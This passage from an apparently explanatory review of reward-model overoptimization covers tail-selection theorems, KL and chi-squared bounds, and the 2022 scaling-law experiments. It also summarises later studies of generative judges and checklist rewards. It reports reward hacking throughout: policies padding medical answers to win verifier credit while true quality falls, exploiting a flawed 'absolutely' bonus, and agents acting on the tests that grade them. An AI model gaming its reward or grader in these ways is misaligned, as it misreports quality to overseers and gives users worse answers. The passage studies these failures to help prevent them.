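Kwa and colleagues give an example of how fragile those theorems are. Suppose the goal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every score includes bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2. Harder selection then raises the average goal among the selected options without limit. If the noise is removed from every option worth more than 1 or less than −1, no score becomes less accurate and nearly a third become exact. But extreme scores now come almost entirely from the mediocre options that still have noise, so the average levels off at 1. Kwa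 and colleagues put this limit at zero, but noise still favours the best of the noisy options. Extreme selection gives a worse result than before because measurement improved for the best options but not for the mediocre ones.

A milder form of this appears when AI models answer questions that have a correct answer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice of the highest-scoring answer as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. A small search then benefits from the higher average, while a very large one is dominated by the wider spread. The wrong answers catch up when the number of answers is roughly

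exp((difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, that happens at about 3,000 answers. Halving both standard deviations would raise the number to about 80 trillion. Greater precision helps far more here than it does with rare faults, where halving the fault rate only doubles the number of answers that can be searched safely.

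Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with an AI model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so real reward models may well meet the conditions for a decline.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give the example, mentioned earlier, in which a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. Their goal is never negative and averages 1, and worse options tend to have larger errors. Among options that score above m, the average goal is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, this average is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.0001 if b is 5. It is lower with the lighter tail because large errors are rarer, so only an even worse option can produce one.

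However, this result depends on measuring optimization pressure by the score. A lighter tail also means that fewer options score above 10. If we measure pressure by the share of options selected instead, the formulas give an average goal of about 0.01 for the top 1%, whatever the value of b. In this example, the loss comes from the connection between bad options and large errors, and the weight of the tail hardly matters.

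### Where the accuracy has to be

If selection depends on the highest scores, a developer with limited resources should improve accuracy there first. *Chasing the Tail* makes this exact for training with a KL penalty. The paper ranks the old policy's outputs from 0 to 1 by true quality and lets the proxy shuffle the ranks. Its Theorem 1 has two parts. The KL divergence depends only on β and not on how the proxy shuffles the outputs. The average true quality after training is

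∫₀¹ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1))

where g(u) is the true rank of the output that the proxy places at rank u. The factor e^(u/β) gives the outputs with the highest proxy ranks far more weight than the rest. When β is 0.1, the top tenth gets about 63% of it.

The paper compares proxies that reverse the order of only the best outputs ("top c% wrong") or only the worst ("worst c% wrong"). The formula gives these averages, where 0.5 means no improvement over the old policy:

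| Ranking error | Mild optimization (β = 0.2) | Strong optimization (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Worst half reversed | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Worst 90% reversed | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Best 10% reversed | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Best half reversed | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A proxy that ranks only the best tenth of options correctly is useless under mild optimization but nearly perfect under strong optimization. A proxy that ranks the best half in reverse order helps at first, but almost all of the gain disappears as optimization gets stronger.

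The training experiments in *Chasing the Tail* support the same conclusion. The proxy was a checklist for grading answers, which an AI model refined by comparing pairs of answers. Using a pair of good answers raised the checklist's accuracy from 66.2% to 67.9% on weaker answers and from 40.3% to 42.2% on stronger ones. Using a pair of excellent answers raised accuracy less on weaker answers, to 66.7%, but more on stronger ones, to 45.8%. In healthcare, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% to 22.4% with the good pair and to 26.5% with the excellent pair.

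Four diverse excellent pairs raised the win rate to 34.4% and delayed the decline in longer training. Four less diverse pairs gave slightly higher accuracy on strong answers but a win rate of only 31.4%, so accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain the win rates.

The theorem also leaves out an important kind of error. When it reverses the worst half, the bad outputs only trade places with each other, and none of them reaches the top. A reward model may instead give its highest score to a rare, bad output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible outputs:

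| Output | How often the old policy produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.88, but full optimization selects C, the worst output. A developer therefore needs a proxy that is accurate on all outputs that could score highly on it, including the bad ones.

In practice, a proxy that fails at the top may be poor elsewhere too. Gui and colleagues compared two ways of predicting where a limit on the search would help, across 65 combinations of tasks and reward models. Accuracy at the top scored 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so accuracy at the top was hardly a better predictor. Some failures were large. On a coding test, one reward model's choice among 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less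 often than a random choice.

### How far a given correlation can be trusted

A correlation does give some guarantee if the new policy stays close enough to the old one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider a proxy that has a correlation of r with the goal under the old policy. They prove that

gain in G ≥ (1/r) · (gain in M − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where each gain is in standard deviations under the old policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average of P(x)/Q(x) under the new policy, minus 1. It penalizes rare outputs much more than KL does, because KL uses the logarithm of that ratio.

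The proof splits the standardized proxy into r times the goal and a remainder with variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the goal.

In the example with three outputs, a policy that always produces A has a χ² of about 1. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.55 standard deviations in true quality, and the actual gain is 1.0. A policy that always produces C has a χ² of 49. The bound allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.2.

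The bound also limits how large a search a given correlation can justify. Picking the best of N outputs gives a χ² of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. If the proxy scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement over random choice up to an N of about 55, and a correlation of 0.99 up to about 1,000. These limits are looser than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb because they mark where selection could become worse than no selection, while the rule of thumb marks where selecting harder stops helping. Both are cautious, since the search needs no limit when the noise is independent and follows a bell curve.

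Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this bound in five simulated tasks. In one, self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of traffic, while the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left other drivers stuck. The true score fell from −2.28 under the old policy to −57.38. With the best chi-squared penalty, it rose to −1.15, close to the −0.93 of a policy trained on the true goal.

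The best KL penalty of the same type reached −1.25, so much of the benefit came from having a suitable penalty at all. In a simulation of insulin dosing, what the penalty compared mattered more. Penalties on changes in the policy's choices failed to beat the old policy, but penalties on changes in the resulting situations, such as unusual blood sugar levels, improved on it considerably. For language models trained on human preferences, chi-squared achieved a slightly higher true score than KL (16.94 against 16.81), and both improved on the old policy's 16.37.

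These figures are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found using the true goal, which a developer would not normally have. A chi-squared penalty is also as large for a rare, excellent output as for a rare fault, so it works best when the old policy already produces good outputs fairly often.

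## Reward models made larger and more accurate

Theorems about heavy tails and correlations assume a particular pattern of error in the proxy. AI developers can't choose that pattern, and can only make a reward model larger or train it on more data, then test how much optimization it withstands. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this systematically, and much later work builds on it.

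### An experiment with a stand-in for people

A reward model learns from people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and it learns to give that answer the higher score. Testing a policy optimized against such a model takes many more human judgments, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the people with a reference judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the reference judge's scores.

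The same judge supplied the training labels and the final scores, so any gap between proxy and goal came from what the proxy had failed to learn. The experiment could not detect a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which can arise because human raters sometimes pick an answer that only looks right.

The experiment optimized with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy step by step so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the reference score rose and then fell.

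One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the reference judge scored at 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the reference score to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, it picked a passable one about potholes, which had a reference score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

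### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, and let R be the gain in the average reference score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. (This β is not the penalty weight β in the previous section.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000 and about 3.2 when n is 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on searches of up to 60,000. The second formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

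To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope, α − 2βd, to zero. The peak is at

d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β

The score peaks at a distance of α/2β, which one caption in the paper wrongly gives as the highest score. Halving β doubles both this distance and the highest score. It also allows a much larger search, because doubling the distance d quadruples the KL divergence. If the peak was at 100 answers, it moves to about 5 million. The score still falls beyond the peak, and at twice the peak distance the whole gain is gone.

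For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, and the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

Here halving β multiplies the distance to the peak by exp(α/β) and the height of the peak by half that factor. If α/β was 2 before the halving, the new peak is about 7.4 times as far out and 3.7 times as high. This curve also turns down after its peak, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

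In the experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of their size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so almost all the benefit of a larger proxy came from the smaller β.

KL distances are not comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement, though it eventually reached a higher peak at a given proxy size. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the reference score, so it affected the goal in the same way as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

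### Which part of the failure shrank

Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to the four varieties of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and even at the start it rises more steeply than the reference score. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between that slope and α as regressional Goodhart. As in the recruiter's regression formula, a fixed share of the optimization goes into selecting errors. Causal failures would look the same in these curves, so they may account for part of the difference.

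"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and at that point extra length doesn't improve them. On this reading, a larger proxy has a smaller β because it scores unfamiliar answers more accurately.

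The curves alone can't prove this interpretation, because independent heavy-tailed noise can also make the goal fall. In best-of-n sampling, however, independent noise can't make the average pick worse than a random answer, because a better answer is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, whatever the shape of the noise. The fitted curve drops below that level once d exceeds α/β. If the formula holds that far out, the proxy's errors must depend on how good the answers are, as they would in the extremal account.

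Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failures because their policies were too weak to plan against a grader. Some later AI agents do act on the tests used to grade them, and these curves may not apply to those agents.

The amount of data mattered as well as the size of the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a prediction error of 0.693. Adding new data helped much more than repeating the same data. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the error to 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and also substantially improved the policy's results.

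When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and reference scores was nearly identical, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit a proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy gained less only because it started from a higher score. A possible explanation is that this training reweights what a policy already tends to produce, and a larger policy starts with a better model of good human answers. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

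Gao and colleagues also guessed that two proxies with the same prediction error would withstand optimization equally well, whether their accuracy came from model size or training data, and found weak support for this. If this were generally true, developers could judge a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set, without training a policy against it.

### More data and larger models since 2022

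The 2022 experiment produced no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If C is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in the goal ≤ σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pC)})

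The first limit is that the policy can't improve much while it stays close to where it started. The second comes from the data, because C comparisons involve at most 2C answers and nothing is known about the quality of any others. About 2pC of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, where p is the relevant fraction, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log(2pC)) standard deviations above average.

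This ceiling rises very slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 38%. The formula also suggests that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimizing further adds risk without any possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a reference judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of C explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reference score, compared with 99.0% for the plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line in C. The data for that proxy therefore show steeply diminishing returns but don't determine the exact formula. The shape was much the same when noise made about a third of the labels differ from the reference judge's true ranking. These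 tests reweighted or picked among existing answers, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet repeated them with policies that change during training.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of language models for reasoning, compares reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all trained on the same human preferences. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers, and training tended to collapse. A KL penalty, a limit on extreme rewards and another adjustment extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. With the largest, answer length stayed much more stable, and training needed none of these precautions. The policy also scored about 3 percentage points higher on a mathematics contest than it did with the smallest.

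The four reward models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, ranged only from 92.0 to 95.2, so they were of little use in predicting this difference. The developers found that a low score usually predicted a poor policy, but the highest score did not always predict the best one.

Size predicts performance less reliably across different families of reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs that each contained a good answer and one altered to exploit a reward model. Their average rates of scoring the good answer higher ranged from 68% to 84%. The model with 20 billion parameters did worse than two others, with 3 and 8 billion, on most kinds of alteration. When the alteration removed hedges, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs.

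### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) directly tested whether a reward model's accuracy on fixed data predicts results in training. A *generative* reward model is a language model that writes out its verdict. Some of the models in the experiment gave only the verdict, and others reasoned in writing first. The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

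The reference judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on pairs of stories on Reddit. It matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. Raychev and colleagues used its verdicts to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict matched the reference judge more often than the others. The researchers then used each judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like that one.

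The reference judge compared the resulting policies, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A policy with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons. The table shows the Elo lead of the best policy from the verdict-only judge over the best policy from the reasoning judge.

| Policy (billion parameters) | Judge (billion parameters) | Lead of the less accurate judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
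|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the less accurate judge produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of them the interval for the difference excluded zero. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%.

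Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal among versions of a single reasoning judge, saved as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final one.

Training raised the accuracy of reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%, and the peak rating of the resulting policy rose from 542 to 803. The policy from the trained judge then got worse while that judge's scores for it kept rising, and by the end of the run it was about level with the policy from the untrained judge.

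Using a larger judge generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4B-parameter policy, replacing a 4B verdict-only judge with a 14B one raised the average rating of the five best versions from 1467 to 1630. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

Larger policies again reached higher peaks, but with a reasoning judge they also peaked earlier. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, which measured distance in KL divergence rather than training steps. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also found that a more capable policy could find a flaw sooner. The reward model in that experiment had a deliberate flaw, a bonus for any answer containing the word "absolutely". Policies that reasoned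 before answering exploited it earlier than policies that didn't, though both ended up using the word almost as often as they could.

The main result of Raychev and colleagues has a serious weakness. The reference judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as all the others, so it may share the preferences of the verdict-only judges. When a different and much larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, or about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the supposedly better policy began with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning was the cause.

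Even so, accuracy on the fixed stories did not predict the reference judge's ratings. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar result for two generative judges with similar scores on standard tests. Rewards from both judges rose steadily during training, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. The policy that collapsed was trained with the larger judge, which had 32 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the other.

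### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Two judges with the same number of errors can train very different policies if their errors fall on different answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors matter in *policy-gradient* training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. A policy has an internal number for each possible output, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of output y changes at the rate

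P(y) · (score of y − average score)

where P(y) is the current probability of y and the average is over everything the policy currently produces.

Under this formula, some errors do little harm. If an output's score is below average, its logit falls, and it makes little difference whether the proxy rates it as poor or terrible. An error on a very improbable output also has little effect, because P(y) is close to zero.

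But the guarantee for improbable outputs weakens quickly as training continues. The theorem of Shang and colleagues covers an output only if its initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. Over-optimization happens late in training, when an output that was once improbable may have become common.

Other errors help, because training on a perfectly accurate proxy can slow down at a mediocre output. Suppose a policy produces an excellent output worth 1 with a probability of 1%, a mediocre one worth 0.8 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise one of very many bad outputs worth −1. The average score is −0.62. With a perfectly accurate proxy, the logit of the mediocre output grows about 17 times as fast as that of the excellent one, because the policy produces it 20 times as often. At first, the excellent output becomes even rarer. Once the policy produces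 almost nothing but the mediocre output, the average score is close to 0.8 and improves very slowly.

If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, the excellent output is the only one above average and the policy moves straight toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent output is rare enough at the start. For the same reason, an error that makes a bad output look mediocre can cause long delays, even if the proxy still ranks the best output first.

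Partial credit can have this effect. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions, such as starting the answer with a verb, at the same time. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one. Giving a point only when the model followed both could teach it both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter rule failed.

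They also built a test of reward models that ignores one kind of harmless error, a wrong ranking in which the worse answers all score below the policy's current average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this test usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Such tests therefore still miss much of what makes a reward model good for training.

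### Accuracy on the answers that training produces

How well benchmark accuracy predicts results also depends on how hard a developer optimizes. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four. They scored 113 reward models on it and then used each to pick the best of 16 answers from a language model. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. Picking from 16 answers is light optimization, with a KL divergence of only about 1.8, and the unchanged policy produced every candidate.

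The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. Very low benchmark scores still predicted poor results, but all models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided they shared the policy's base model and had learned from the prompts used in reinforcement learning. If either condition was not met, results dropped sharply. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of using the finished reward model.

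*Nemotron-Cascade* similarly reports that training often became unstable or collapsed when it included prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the team used only prompts from the reward model's training data. They also left out mathematics, where the reward model was less reliable. Including it had lowered the score on a mathematics test by 2 percentage points.

These results suggest that accuracy on the answers that optimization produces is what limits extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models are often more accurate on these answers because they generalize better to unfamiliar ones. A test set of ordinary answers can fail to measure this accuracy at all.

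A more direct way to get this accuracy is to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers and to retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate what their reinforcement-learning curve implies for this method. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and start each with a fresh reward model. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

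With a single reward model, R is βd at its peak. Four rounds over the same total distance raise it to βd(1 + log 4), about 2.4 times as much. The α term stays the same, so retraining reduces the part of the failure that Gao and colleagues call extremal but doesn't change the regressional part. This calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

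Because of the logarithm, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimization, but with smaller gains each round. Fresh human comparisons are also slow and expensive to collect. Developers can get excellent answers more cheaply from a stronger AI model, but *Chasing the Tail* warns that a reward model trained on them may learn superficial traits of the stronger model's answers instead of what makes them good.

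## AI answers graded by checklist

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so when training goes wrong, a developer can't easily tell whether the model measured the answers inaccurately or left out a quality that matters. A written checklist makes these two problems easier to separate, because the list sets out what counts and a verifier, here another AI model, only applies it. A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes, but the list may still leave something out.

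Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both problems in the same training runs. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own checklist, with about 26 items on average in a sample of 500. An item might ask whether the answer lists at least three symptoms of a disease, or whether it advises the user to see a doctor. The reward was

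M = Σ w · v / Σ w

where w is an item's weight, and v is 1 if the verifier accepts that the answer meets the item and 0 if not.

Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies served as reference judges. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier matched the judges' majority verdict on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while the strong one matched it on 92% of items in both subjects.

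When the judges used the checklist, they could disagree with the verifier only about whether an answer met an item. They also compared answers without the checklist, which could reveal damage to qualities it left out.

### Credit for items the answers did not meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the verifier had newly begun to accept. They counted a new acceptance as wrong only if all three judges rejected the item. With the weak verifier, the share of new acceptances that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

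Most of the 83% agreement was on items that the answers failed to meet. The judges gave the untrained model only about a quarter of the available medical credit. The weak verifier wrongly accepted 10% of all medical items, so roughly a third of the credit it gave was wrong before training began. The same calculation gives a little under a fifth for the strong verifier. During training, the strong verifier's share of wrong credit stayed near that level, while the weak verifier's almost doubled.

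The climb may have happened because training favoured answers that misled the verifier, or because the policy ran out of real improvements and the verifier's ordinary mistakes made up more of the new gains. Either way, the weak verifier's score stopped being a useful guide to answer quality. In medicine it kept rising to the end of training, but the judges' checklist score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with checklists written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

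Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the judges. But in medicine, wrong credits again made up about 39% of new credits at the start, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model sort 53,447 wrong credits. In 36% of them, the verifier accepted an item with several parts when the answer met only some. In 35%, it read something into the answer that was not there, and in 29%, it accepted a related or more general statement in place of the one required.

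Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without outside judges. They had the policy write answers with the checklist in view, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the judges' checklist score. But the method treats answers that follow the checklist as ideal, so it can't detect a fault in the checklist. With the strong verifier, the likelihood kept rising almost to the end of training, and the judges' other comparison shows why that was misleading.

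### Better marks for worse answers

After training with the strong verifier in medicine, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Judges from the same three models, working without the checklist, preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
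| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

A stronger verifier still reduced the damage. Training with the weak verifier lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong one. This may be partly because the weak verifier gave more credit for padding. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length after training with the weak verifier, compared with 2.8 times with the strong one. Even in science, the model trained with the strong verifier won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the checklist.

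Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the checklists caused the remaining loss because they mostly rewarded answers for including things. Items of that kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, probably because it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include this" items that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Reminders to consult a doctor and similar disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

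The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Among answers to the same question, those that met more "include this" items tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors may simply reflect the extra length. The decline in overall quality was smaller on HealthBench questions, at 0.24 points, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's checklists are more balanced. But the policy never trained on those checklists, so their balance can't explain the smaller decline.

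The reversal may also be larger because the judges were instructed to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. No doctors compared the trained and untrained models' answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run in each setting.

### The same items, added up differently

A checklist can mention everything important and still give a policy the wrong incentives, depending on how the items combine into a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests this by keeping the items and changing only how they combine. Its main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical checklists from the same collection.

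In a weighted sum, two items with equal weights earn equal reward, even if one is much harder to meet. A policy that misses an emergency can therefore make up the lost reward by reminding the user to drink water. One policy trained on a weighted sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for this case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

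The researchers' alternative groups related items and gives credit only if an answer meets every item in the group. Suppose a group has three items of weight 1, and the policy meets each of the two easy items 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. In a weighted sum, an extra percentage point on any item raises the expected score by the same amount. With grouping, if the items are independent, an extra percentage point on the hard item raises it by 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 times that amount, nine times as much as the 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27 for an easy item.

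The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares these rewards by *appropriateness*, the score on physicians' criteria not used in training, and by coverage of HealthBench's ordinary checklists.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
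| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original items in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original items, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with cancelling conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original items recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and shorter answers recovered almost none of it. A single score for the whole list did as well as all-or-nothing credit. None of the successful rewards credited any item separately.

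The researchers could see the bad incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. With the weighted sum, naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With the rewritten groups, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points and deleting the advice lowered it by 2.2. Recommending a needless test, which had not lowered the reward before, now lowered it by 5.8.

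*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents these results as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, but that explanation could still account for much of the loss. Even the best reward in the table recovered less than 40% of it. The groups' scores are still added together, so a policy can still gain by writing more, and answers trained on the rewritten groups were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The cancelling conditions also add requirements that were missing from the original list.

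Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general conversation but raised it by 16.0 in creative writing. In science, regrouping the original items recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. When AI judges compared science answers without a checklist, one preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of pairs and another in 90%, so it is unclear whether science answers got worse.

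### Counting the unnecessary sentences

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) compares checklist coverage to a search engine's recall, the share of relevant pages that it finds. A search engine that returns every page on the internet has perfect recall but is useless, so people also measure precision, the share of its results that are relevant. This is a different use of the word from low measurement noise. The paper defines an answer's precision as the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct.

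To judge necessity, a grader matches sentences to checklist items. Each item has one unit of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that address it. Four sentences making the same point receive a quarter each, and sentences with too little total credit count as unnecessary. The reward combines coverage R and precision P in a harmonic mean:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

If an answer covers 80% of the checklist but only 20% of its sentences are useful, it scores 0.32. An answer with 50% on both measures scores 0.50. The ordinary average would be 0.50 for both answers.

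Ryu and colleagues used the same medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues to train a model of the same size and type, with one grader assigning every reward. They then had GPT-5.4 compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without using the checklist.

| Reward | Wins against untrained model | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 22.6% | 2,432 |
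| Standard checklist | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
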